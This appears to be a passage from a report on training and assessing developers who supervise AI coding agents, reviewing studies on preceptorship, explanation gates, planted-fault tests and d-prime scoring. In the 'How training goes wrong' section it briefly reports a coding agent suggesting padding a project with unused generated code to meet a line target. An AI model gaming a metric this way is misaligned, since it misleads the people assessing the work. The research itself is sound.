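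Russinovich is the chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud business, and Hanselman is a vice president for its developer community. Their article proposes something like this session as a permanent arrangement at work. They think coding agents help senior engineers but slow down newcomers, who can't yet judge the output, so companies are tempted to stop hiring newcomers. They recommend preceptorship, a nursing term for a period when an experienced nurse trains a new one on the ward.

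Each preceptor would take on three to five early-career developers for at least a year in a real product team, whereas traditional teams often have about ten juniors per lead. The learners would join in prompting, debugging and reviewing, and preceptors would explain the judgements they normally keep to themselves. The coding assistant would have a learner mode that asks questions before it writes code, quizzes learners on key decisions and tracks their weaknesses. Preceptors could read the chat logs to see where learners need help.

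The article acknowledges that newcomers reduce a team's capacity at first but does not estimate the loss. A preceptor who spends two hours a week with each of four learners gives up a full working day. According to LeadDev's *A model for growing the next generation of developers* (2026), Russinovich and Hanselman admit that delivery would slow and investors could be hard to convince. Hospitals accept the expense because replacing trained nurses costs more. That argument is weaker if the trained developers leave, and *A Public 1-1 for Software Engineering Preceptorship* (2026), an episode of the pair's podcast, discusses the risk that other companies will poach them.

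The article reports no trial, and as of March 2026 a follow-up on how to implement the idea was only under consideration. Microsoft sells coding assistants, so it has an interest in a plan that gives every learner an "effectively unlimited" budget for running AI models. The proposal is still sensible because it puts the learner next to an expert while real decisions are being made.

Hanselman told LeadDev that he wanted a relationship of equals in which the learner can ask anything, but preceptors would also assess learners and read their chats with the agent. Learners who know this may stop asking the agent basic questions, which are the ones a preceptor most needs to see. It would be safer to have someone else assess the learners, or to let learners choose which logs to share.

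### Practising one role at a time

Researchers have tested some cheaper designs. *AgentForge* (Fang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a platform where a learner plays one of four roles in repairing a bug while AI agents play the other three. The planner works out the cause and writes a repair plan. The author turns the plan into code, the reviewer approves the code or sends it back, and the tester decides whether the test results justify finishing. In the study, 37 students from an advanced software engineering course tried the roles on real bugs from tqdm, a tool that draws progress bars. The study had no comparison group.

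Everyone who played planner or author finished, as did 29 of 36 reviewers and 29 of 31 testers. Finishing meant that the final code passed its tests, and AI agents did most of the work, so these rates are weak evidence about the learners. Reviewing took longest, about seven minutes compared with three or four for the other roles. Reviewers always got a harder bug than planners and authors, which may explain part of the difference.

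After the exercise, students rated their understanding of repair workflows at 4.3 out of 5, up from 3.8, and their readiness to take part in one at 4.0, up from 3.4. Their ratings for instructing agents and for verifying agents' output rose too little to rule out chance. Students averaged 83% on a knowledge test, but only 20% answered correctly on interpreting test evidence, the part closest to a supervisor's decision. They took the test only at the end, so it can't measure improvement. The study therefore found no evidence that supervision improved.

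The platform also had an AI Coach that drafted the learner's response on request. Students submitted the draft word for word in 85% of the 130 turns after a request. On the study's 100-point quality scale, unedited Coach drafts averaged 95, while responses written without the Coach averaged 58. A trainer grading these responses would have given the highest marks for copying. Fang and colleagues recommend reducing the support as learners gain experience, which their Coach didn't do.

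### Making novices explain the code

Better evidence supports the "explanation gate" that Sankaranarayanan tested in autumn 2025. Novices who had to explain AI-written code before using it later fixed a planted bug far more often than those who had used AI freely.

At the gate, novices had to explain how the code worked, and a second AI model scored the answer from 1 to 5. "It adds the button" would get a 1, because it only restates the purpose. Unlocking the code took at least a 3, which required explaining how the parts worked together. Novices who scored lower got a leading question. On average, they reached the gate between six and seven times and needed 2.4 attempts each time. Most rejected answers (62%) only repeated the prompt or the names in the code.

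Explaining took about 14 minutes of a 65-minute build. At first, 72% of the group called the gate annoying or an obstacle, yet 64% of those who later fixed the bug said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. Among people who used AI freely, the six who fixed the bug had asked for an average of 4.2 explanations per session, while those who failed had asked for 0.4. Some learners evidently ask for explanations without a gate, though they may also have been the stronger programmers.

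This study measured learners' skill directly instead of asking them to rate themselves, but the skill was repairing their own code. They never had to decide whether to stop an agent or reject its work. The gate also stayed equally strict throughout, so the study can't show whether learners keep explaining code to themselves after it is removed.

### Adding a human partner

*Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether working with a partner makes people more careful with AI. The participants were ten pairs of computer science students who already knew each other. Each student worked on three programming problems for 17 minutes each: one alone with an AI, one with their partner and a shared AI, and one with their partner and a separate AI each. The AI mostly gave hints, but students could get code from it.

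| Setting | Share of code from the AI | Felt responsible for understanding suggestions (out of 7) | Subtasks finished (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone with AI | 23.1% | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Partner and shared AI | 1.4% | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Partner and separate AIs | 1.2% | 2.6 | 1.4 |

Daryanto and colleagues think that students copied less because their partner could see what they asked the AI. One student said they didn't want to be "looked down upon" for relying on it. But students with separate AIs copied just as little, and they felt no more responsible than when they worked alone. Having somebody to talk to may better explain why they copied less. The one pair that still took 56% of its code from the AI hardly spoke to each other.

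The students changed how they used AI and said they learned more, but nobody tested them afterwards. They were also writing short programs with hints, which is different from supervising an agent that edits a whole project, so the study is weak evidence about supervision. Still, having two learners share one agent takes almost no extra resources, and it gives them a reason to say their thoughts aloud when no expert is available.

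### A curriculum built around judgement

A whole degree programme needs more than exercises. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (Mahmoud, September 2026) proposes teaching supervision through subjects that software engineering courses already cover, such as version control, the practice of recording every version of the code so that people can compare versions and go back to an earlier one.

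| Existing subject | As a supervision skill | Example from the invoicing website |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Giving the agent a bounded task and criteria for accepting the result | Writing "only an invoice's owner can delete it" |
| Testing | Checking the work independently of the agent | Trying to delete another customer's invoice |
| Version control | Keeping the agent's changes separate, reading the diff and being able to undo them | Restoring the old delete function after a bad change |
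| Architecture | Deciding which parts the agent may change | Keeping it out of the payment code |
| Security | Giving the agent as little access as possible | Letting it work only with made-up customer data |

Students would have to explain what the code does and why, in enough detail to predict its behaviour. They would have to verify it with evidence that doesn't come from the model that wrote it, and modify it when a requirement changes, without just repeating the original conversation with the AI. They would also have to disclose the AI's part in the work and take responsibility for the result. Modifying the code is probably the most revealing test, because a polished first version can hide that nobody understands it.

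The framework has five levels of AI use, from criticizing AI output to supervising agents that change a whole project. Teachers choose a level to suit the lesson, so a first-year exercise in tracing code might still ban AI. In a final-year project at the top level, the team would agree on the agent's task, permissions, acceptance tests and a way to undo its work before the agent started. Afterwards, at least two members would have to be able to explain the change.

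Mahmoud calls the framework a design hypothesis and says there isn't yet a mature body of evidence on how people learn with agents that work on whole projects.

*Coding with AI* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) bases its proposal on 57 selected YouTube videos in which experienced professionals discussed coding with AI. It concludes that degree courses should put more weight on problem-solving, architecture and code review, and include early projects that use AI tools. This proposal and Mahmoud's largely agree on what to teach, but they differ more on protected practice. Mahmoud reserves some of that practice for work without AI, because students need independent skill before they can criticize an agent's work.

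YouTube videos show reasonably well what worries developers, such as losing the jobs in which juniors used to become experts, but they are poor evidence of how people learn. Neither proposal has been tested in a trial. Mahmoud's is more useful because trainers can turn the four demands into exercises straight away, whereas "more code review" leaves them to work out what a student should be able to do.

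### How training goes wrong

A sound procedure can quickly become paperwork. *Is This Code Mine?* followed 18 pairs of students who had one week in autumn 2026 to build an application of at least 100,000 lines with coding agents. To keep the students in control, the rules required them to write a specification before each part of the code, label every saved change and record every session.

Agents committed 69% of the specifications, sometimes after a prompt of a few words. One in seven specifications was committed together with the code it should have preceded, and one team rewrote its project's history to backdate its specifications. Three teams reached 100,000 lines, all by adding generated code that the application never used, in one case at the agent's suggestion. The line target made this padding worse, because it rewarded volume and the median project had only about 11,000 lines.

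The study recommends enforcing the process with tools and assessing what students can specify, review and explain. Tools would prevent backdating by confirming that a specification came first, but they can't confirm that anybody thought about it. The copied Coach drafts and the empty answers at the explanation gate are examples of the same problem. A trainer can make rote answers harder by asking about the specific change. For example, "Which line would you check first, and what would make you reject it?" takes more thought than "Have you reviewed the code?"

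Exercises also fail when the agent always gets them right, because students then have little reason to read the code. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) point out that AI models often solve introductory tasks correctly, so they planted small faults in correct AI answers for 917 students on a first-year programming course in Auckland. Students often repaired the planted faults by editing the code. When a fault came from their own unclear prompt, they were more likely to rewrite the prompt, so the exercise gave them practice at both kinds of repair. The analysis compared the two kinds of fault, so it can't show whether students read AI code more carefully afterwards.

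The Auckland platform tried to plant a fault in every correct answer and warned students to expect errors. This gives students practice at finding a fault, but not at deciding whether there is one, which a supervisor has to do first. A better set of exercises would mix sound work with work that is obviously wrong, subtly wrong, or fine in itself but unsuitable for the project. Mahmoud adds answers that are correct for the wrong reason, which learners will otherwise accept without further checking.

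Finally, a lesson can depend too much on one tool. The explanation gate ran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the AI partner in the study of pairs was GPT-4.1-mini. Both models are now well out of date, as would be any course built around how they behaved. In the sample session, "this agent hides timing bugs with pauses" may stop being true with the next release, but "make the bug happen every time before you trust a fix" will still be good advice. Trainers can check which kind of lesson they have taught by having learners supervise a similar task with a different agent, since anything the learners have to relearn was probably specific to the first tool.

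## How to assess supervision from the record of the work

A trainer can't tell whether a learner is ready to supervise agents alone just by looking at the software they produce, because a good agent can write good code even when it is supervised poorly. *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) describes an experienced developer whose agent-written code passed 112 of 136 tests on an unfamiliar program. When the researchers asked how the solution worked, the developer replied, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files."

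### Why finished code is weak evidence

In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) define a task's "AI floor" as the success rate of the best lazy strategy, such as pasting the task into the AI and submitting whatever comes back. If the agent gets a task right half the time without help, a learner who can't supervise at all will also pass half the time. They calculate that a trainer would need three times as many of these tasks to measure learners as precisely as with tasks the agent never gets right alone. With a floor of 10%, the trainer would need only about 1.2 times as many.

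A trainer can estimate the floor before any learner sees the task by running the agent on it repeatedly and accepting everything. After five straight failures, the floor could still be as high as 45%, and it takes 29 to show with 95% confidence that it is below 10%. The trainer should try several lazy strategies, such as pasting in the task piece by piece, because learners will find the one that works. A careful supervisor must also be able to pass, or the task only shows that the agent can't do it.

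Peh and colleagues, who write about office work with an AI assistant rather than coding agents, found that many of the familiar ways of making a task hard don't stop current AI. It is still possible to write tasks on which answers copied straight from the AI score poorly. In grading tests for their own exam, only one of 155 such answers reached the passing standard.

Such tasks will become harder to write as agents improve, so a trainer also needs evidence of what the person did. Mahmoud argues that handing work to an agent should increase the amount of evidence that others can check.

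### Approval and understanding

The easiest evidence to get is a record that a person approved the change. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that someone who understands nothing can pass an approval step, because it only requires a yes or no. He defines a rubber stamp as an approval the person would have given whatever the agent produced. A one-word "yes" can follow careful reading, but in the record it looks the same as a rubber stamp.

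Lumbroso's remedy is to record, with each important decision, what would have reversed it. A developer on the invoicing website might write:

```text
Accepted the new delete function.
It can only reach the logged-in customer's invoices.
I would have rejected it if it looked up invoices by number alone.
```

A trainer can test the last line by showing the developer a similar change that does look up invoices by number alone. If the developer accepts that one too, the stated reason probably had little effect on the decision.

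It's easy to write down the consequence of a mistake, such as "If this is wrong, we lose a week," instead of something that helps predict when the developer would say no. Lumbroso and his collaborators checked ten of their own entries and found this fault in all ten.

Lumbroso also proposes a fuller test for decisions made by AI agents. A reader who has seen only the record predicts whether a particular change to the task would alter the decision, and a fresh run of the same model shows whether the reader was right. Nobody has run this test yet, and Lumbroso's evidence is mostly his own experience. People remember their first answer, so a trainer who wanted to test them this way would have to use a new change with the same feature.

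### What seniors saw in juniors' prompts

An approval record covers only the end of the session. In the third phase of their study, Feng and colleagues gave senior engineers much more of the record. Five seniors, none of whom had helped choose the debugging exercise, each reviewed the work of two of the ten juniors who had attempted it. After six minutes learning about the task and its three bugs, they had twelve minutes per junior to look at the code, the prompts and the agent's answers, the junior's written account of the bugs, and data such as how long the junior took and which suggestions they accepted.

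The seniors found things to teach even in 12 minutes. One noticed that J4's final code contained changes unrelated to the bugs and advised reading the diffs more closely. Another was pleased that J1 had told the agent its suggestion didn't work. Three of the five wanted juniors to also use ordinary tools such as debuggers and logs, and one called some of the prompting "a kind of a lazy use of AI".

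The seniors' conclusions about the juniors themselves are harder to trust. One senior thought that J6's plainly worded prompts suggested familiarity with React and that J8's short technical prompts often led J8 astray. But J8 fixed all three bugs in 25 minutes, and J6 still had one left after 30. Another senior saw the question "What does handleDateRangeChange do?" and inferred that the junior felt overwhelmed. A calm person who had just opened an unfamiliar program might ask the same thing.

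No junior had more than one reviewer, so the study can't show whether two seniors would have judged the same record alike. The seniors disagreed about whether prompts were worth reviewing. One thought prompts revealed a developer's reasoning, and another compared reviewing them to scrutinizing someone's use of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions.

Feng and colleagues nevertheless propose "Prompt & Code Reviews", in which a senior looks at the code together with a short account of how the junior got there. The account would have three parts:

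- the problem and the result the junior expected
- the prompts that mattered most, and how the junior was using the agent at the time
- a few sentences, written by the junior, on why they chose this approach

Juniors could pick the two or three most important prompts themselves, because a full history would take too long to read and may contain false starts they would rather not show. This makes sense for coaching but is a serious weakness in assessment, because a learner can leave out the prompt that went wrong. An assessor should choose at least some of the prompts, such as the first one after a failed test. Feng and colleagues haven't tested the reviews and say the effect on workload and critical thinking still needs study.

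### Logging interventions

Prompts show what a learner told the agent but often not why. The three-line log of interventions that Shakiba and Chaffey recommend can fill this gap. In their own analysis, they also separated what a student did from how the student carried it out, which adds a fourth line. An entry for the invoicing website might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What prompted it? | The agent's new report selects invoices by the date someone entered them. |
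| Why did you act? | Accountants go by the date printed on the invoice, so late entries would land in the wrong month. |
| What did you do? | I sent the work back. |
| How did you do it? | I gave the agent an invoice dated 31 January and entered on 3 February, and asked for a test that puts it in January. |

An assessor can compare this entry with the prompts and the diff, but an entry like "Fixed the report" has no details to compare. Of the 172 interventions in the first-year students' journals, 23 (13%) were so vague that the researchers couldn't tell what the student had done, even with the surrounding conversation.

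A log of interventions depends on the learner to notice a problem and write it down, so a missing entry doesn't prove that they did nothing. It also leaves out good decisions not to intervene. A trainer could ask the learner to record one or two of these per session, such as choosing to let a long test run finish.

### What developers ask for, do and understand

Qiao and colleagues combine several kinds of evidence in a method they call "Say, Do, Understand". "Say" covers the person's prompts, "Do" covers what a screen recording shows, such as running tests or watching the agent, and "Understand" covers what the person can explain afterwards. They keep the three separate because asking an agent to run a test, running it oneself and knowing what the result means are different things.

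They tried the method in March 2026 on ten developers with at least three years of professional experience. Each had up to two and a quarter hours to add a tournament planner to an unfamiliar golf program of about 67,000 lines, using GitHub Copilot. After each task, the developers explained how they had worked (scored from 0 to 3) and how their solution worked (0 to 4). Graders compared the second answer with the code the developer had submitted, so a good general description of such a feature wasn't enough. The maximum total score for the first two tasks was 14.

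The researchers then divided the developers at the middle of the group, once by tests passed and once by understanding.

| Group | People | Tests passed (of 136) | Understanding (of 14) | Prompts asking the agent to check | Time spent watching the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watchful Directors | 4 | 104.5 | 10.8 | about 17% | 25% |
| Hands-off Delegator | 1 | 112 | 0 | 30% | 12% |
| Close Steerer | 1 | 31 | 10 | 7% | 38% |
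| Detail Specifiers | 4 | 43.5 | 8.5 | 20% | 11% |

(The 17% comes from working backwards from the paper's group averages.)

The two groups that most often asked the agent to check its work spent the least time running tests themselves. This is a warning for anyone who plans to give marks for prompts like "verify that this works". But the result is fragile, because one of those groups is a single person, and the other, the Detail Specifiers, spent more time than any other group reviewing the agent's changes before accepting them. The share of the session spent on each kind of checking differed by no more than 4.8 percentage points between the five developers who understood most and the five who understood least.

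The two people whose results didn't match are more informative. The Hands-off Delegator would pass an assessment based on working code, while the Close Steerer would fail it despite explaining the work well. An employer might reasonably hesitate over both, but they need different training.

Scores for explanations can also understate what people know, because someone who knows a lot may give a short answer. Students also explained code poorly before coding agents existed. Peh and colleagues cite research from 2021 in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain code they had submitted, including many whose code passed every test. A weak explanation is therefore a reason to ask a follow-up question, such as what would happen if two people deleted the same invoice at once. It doesn't prove that the learner handed everything to the agent.

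Peh and colleagues recommend locking the work and switching off the AI before asking such questions. They would count an answer as correct if it accurately describes the learner's work, even when the work is wrong. Otherwise a learner would lose marks twice for one mistake, and the trainer couldn't tell whether the learner had misunderstood the code or only made a bad decision.

### Framing, judging and steering

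A learner can get a poor result for several reasons, and one overall mark doesn't show which. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Framing, Judging, Steering*, divide work with AI into three skills:

- Framing means turning a vague problem into a clear task before the AI starts.
- Judging means finding what is wrong with the output and deciding how far to trust it.
- Steering means giving corrections that improve the next version.

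A developer who asks for "a delete button" without saying who may delete invoices has framed the task badly. If the developer then reads the diff and doesn't notice that the ownership check is missing, they have judged the work badly. If they notice the gap but write only "make this safer", they have steered the agent badly.

In June 2026, Apartsin and Aperstein made five claims about these skills. Poor framing spoils the later work, and better steering can't fix it. Judging limits steering, because people can't correct flaws they haven't noticed. The three skills are separate, so someone may be good at one and poor at another. Judging depends on knowing the subject, so it carries over to new subjects less well than framing does. Practising all three means the person still does the thinking while the AI does the work.

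The claim about judging and steering is plausible, but the limit can't be absolute. A supervisor who has missed the ownership gap can still ask for a test to check that every function rejects the wrong customer, and the agent may then find and fix the gap. The supervisor needs to know that this kind of mistake is common, but doesn't have to spot this one.

Apartsin and Aperstein built an online system that scores each skill. It gives the learner a vague problem, then a plausible solution with two to four hidden flaws, and then a chance to correct that solution. So far they have tested it only on 80 simulated learners. One AI model wrote answers in ten subjects, from algorithms to corporate finance, as if it were strong or weak at each skill, and another model graded the answers.

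The grades for framing and steering mostly followed the skill each was meant to measure. The judging grades followed judging skill perfectly, but only because the researchers had the strong judges select every planted flaw and the weak ones select few or none. Better judging also raised steering grades by 0.27 points on a three-point scale, while better steering raised them by 0.43. This fits the claim that judging limits steering but is far from proof. Simulated learners who were weak at framing and judging but strong at steering still got better steering grades, which would be surprising if the limit were strict.

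No human learner has taken part in this test. Apartsin and Aperstein have prepared a study in which three experts would grade 40 transcripts and check whether the planted flaws are real, but they hadn't run it when the paper appeared. The three skills are still a sensible way to organize feedback, but not yet a good basis for deciding who passes.

### A test with planted faults

Judging is the easiest of the three skills to measure, because a trainer who plants the faults knows the right answers. In an invented example, a trainer collects 20 changes that agents made to the invoicing website. Eight contain a fault, such as a missing ownership check or a weakened test, and 12 are sound. Two learners review all 20 and flag the ones they would send back.

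The hit rate is the share of faulty changes a learner flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound ones. A measure called d-prime combines them:

d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 0.674 and 25% becomes −0.674.

| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes flagged | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
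| Sound changes flagged | 3 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Hit rate | 75% | 87.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 25% | 75% |
| z(hit rate) | 0.674 | 1.150 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −0.674 | 0.674 |
| d-prime | 1.35 | 0.48 |

B catches one more fault than A but is worse at telling faulty changes from sound ones. B flags 16 of the 20 changes, and a learner who flagged all 20 would catch all eight faults without having to tell them from the sound changes.

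In one model of review, each change gives the reviewer some feeling of wrongness, usually stronger for faulty changes, and the reviewer flags any change for which that feeling exceeds a threshold. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models that check other models' answers, explains d-prime as how far apart flawed and sound work look to the reviewer. The threshold is separate from d-prime. If A lowered the threshold enough to catch seven faults, A would wrongly flag about five sound changes, compared with B's nine.

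B should practise telling real faults from harmless oddities, while A might only need to lower the threshold for sending back risky code. The right threshold depends on the stakes. Sending back a sound change to a prototype wastes time, but missing a fault in the payment code could cost a customer money. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that in human oversight, measures such as accuracy can hide a shift in how much evidence people require. A trainer should therefore report the hit rate and false-alarm rate along with d-prime.

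Twenty changes are too few to rank these learners with any confidence. Their d-primes differ by 0.87, with a standard error (how much the gap typically varies by chance) of about 0.93. If their hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, each learner would have to review nearly 90 changes for the gap to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. Short tests also often produce a hit rate of 100% or a false-alarm rate of 0%, for which z is infinite. The usual fix, which Peh and colleagues recommend, is to add 0.5 to each count of flagged changes and 1 to each total. That would lower A's score to 1.20 and B's to 0.35.

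The trainer also needs rules for scoring. Learners should have to point to the fault to get credit, because someone who flags a faulty change for its variable names is right only by luck. Some faults should matter more than others. Peh and colleagues would let a serious failure cap the result, so that good work elsewhere can't make up for it. On the invoicing website, missing a fault that shows customers each other's invoices might be such a failure.

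A planted-fault test measures only whether people notice problems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates monitoring from intervention, which also requires the opportunity and ability to stop or change what the system does. A learner who is good at finding planted faults in saved diffs should therefore also supervise a live run.

### Whether graders agree

Anything beyond counting planted faults requires someone to judge the record, and graders differ. Shakiba and Chaffey independently sorted the students' interventions by type of action and agreed on 91% of them. Their kappa was 0.865, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. This is reassuring about the log's categories, but it is much easier to recognize that a student "changed the prompt" than to judge whether the change was wise.

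In Qiao and colleagues' study, three AI models graded the explanations. Their agreement, measured on a similar scale called alpha, was 0.88 for explanations of the process and 0.81 for explanations of the solution. The researchers had revised the grading rules and regraded the same answers until agreement reached at least 0.80, so agreement might be lower on new answers. Agreement among models also doesn't show that people would agree with them. Apartsin and Aperstein cite research in which agreement between AI graders and human experts fell to between 0.1 and 0.3 on difficult judgements.

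A trainer can check fairly easily whether graders agree by having two experts grade the same ten records separately, compare their grades and look for the reasons behind any disagreement. If one consistently gives lower grades, they can adjust for that. If they disagree about which learners are good, the criteria need work before anyone uses them to fail a learner. They should repeat the comparison now and then, because graders can become stricter or more lenient over time. Two graders can also agree and both be wrong, for example if both are impressed by long prompts, so it is worth checking whether learners with high grades also do well on planted faults.

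### Performing for the record

Learners who know what the assessor will look at have a reason to produce it even when they aren't supervising the agent. If time spent testing counts, they can rerun the tests while looking at something else. If the log counts, they can ask the agent to write it. Screen recordings are harder to fake, but a learner can still leave a diff open for ten minutes without reading it.

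The student projects in *Is This Code Mine?* show how unreliable a record can be when people keep it themselves. The course required students to save every session with the agent, but only 48% of the agents' saved changes fell within two hours of a saved session. Students' estimates of their own share of the code were also unrelated to what they had declared in the project's history. Of the 15 students whose estimates could be compared with that history, 11 had never declared any handwritten or hand-edited code, yet they typically credited themselves with 20% of the project's code. Some may have forgotten to label their work, or counted their ideas as code.

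A record that the learner can't edit is more reliable. A separate activity log kept by GitHub, the website that stored the code, showed that the team had backdated its specifications. Asking the learner about the specific change also helps, since a learner who let the agent write their log will struggle to say what they would have done if the test had failed.

Peh and colleagues leave speed out of the score because the fastest person will always be the one who submits the AI's work without reading it.

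### Privacy

More complete records are also more intrusive. Prompts can reveal confusion, half-formed ideas and questions a junior would rather not ask a colleague. At work they may contain customers' data or company secrets. In Feng and colleagues' study, nine of the 20 engineers didn't know whether their employer could read their prompts.

Learners should know in advance what the trainer records, who will see it and when it will be deleted. As with preceptors, keeping coaching records out of the grade is safer. The trainer can instead assess the learner in a separate session on a practice project with made-up data, although this provides less material.

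### Testing with a new agent and a new codebase

A learner may do well only because they know one program and how one agent tends to behave. Peh and colleagues point out that performance on one task only weakly predicts performance on another, so a fair assessment needs many tasks. The agent adds more variation, since it can respond differently to the same prompt. When assessing how well learners review, a trainer can avoid this variation by giving everyone the same saved runs. Assessing how well they steer requires a live agent, so one unlucky run shouldn't decide the result.

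Peh and colleagues would measure every task's AI floor again after a model update, because a task that relied on a mistake the old model often made may now be trivial. Some tasks stay useful for longer because the learner has to act on new information. For example, the trainer can let the agent start on the monthly report and, a few minutes later, tell the learner that the report must also include cancelled invoices. A learner who submits the agent's first answer without acting on the message will fail, however good the model is. A learner who only pastes the message into the chat may still pass, so the trainer should check what the agent does with it.

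Switching to a different agent is useful for assessing learners as well as for checking a lesson, but the trainer should change one thing at a time. The learner first supervises the new agent on the familiar program, then the familiar agent on a new program about a subject they know. If they struggle only with the new program, they may have been relying on their memory of the old one and need practice finding their way around unfamiliar code.
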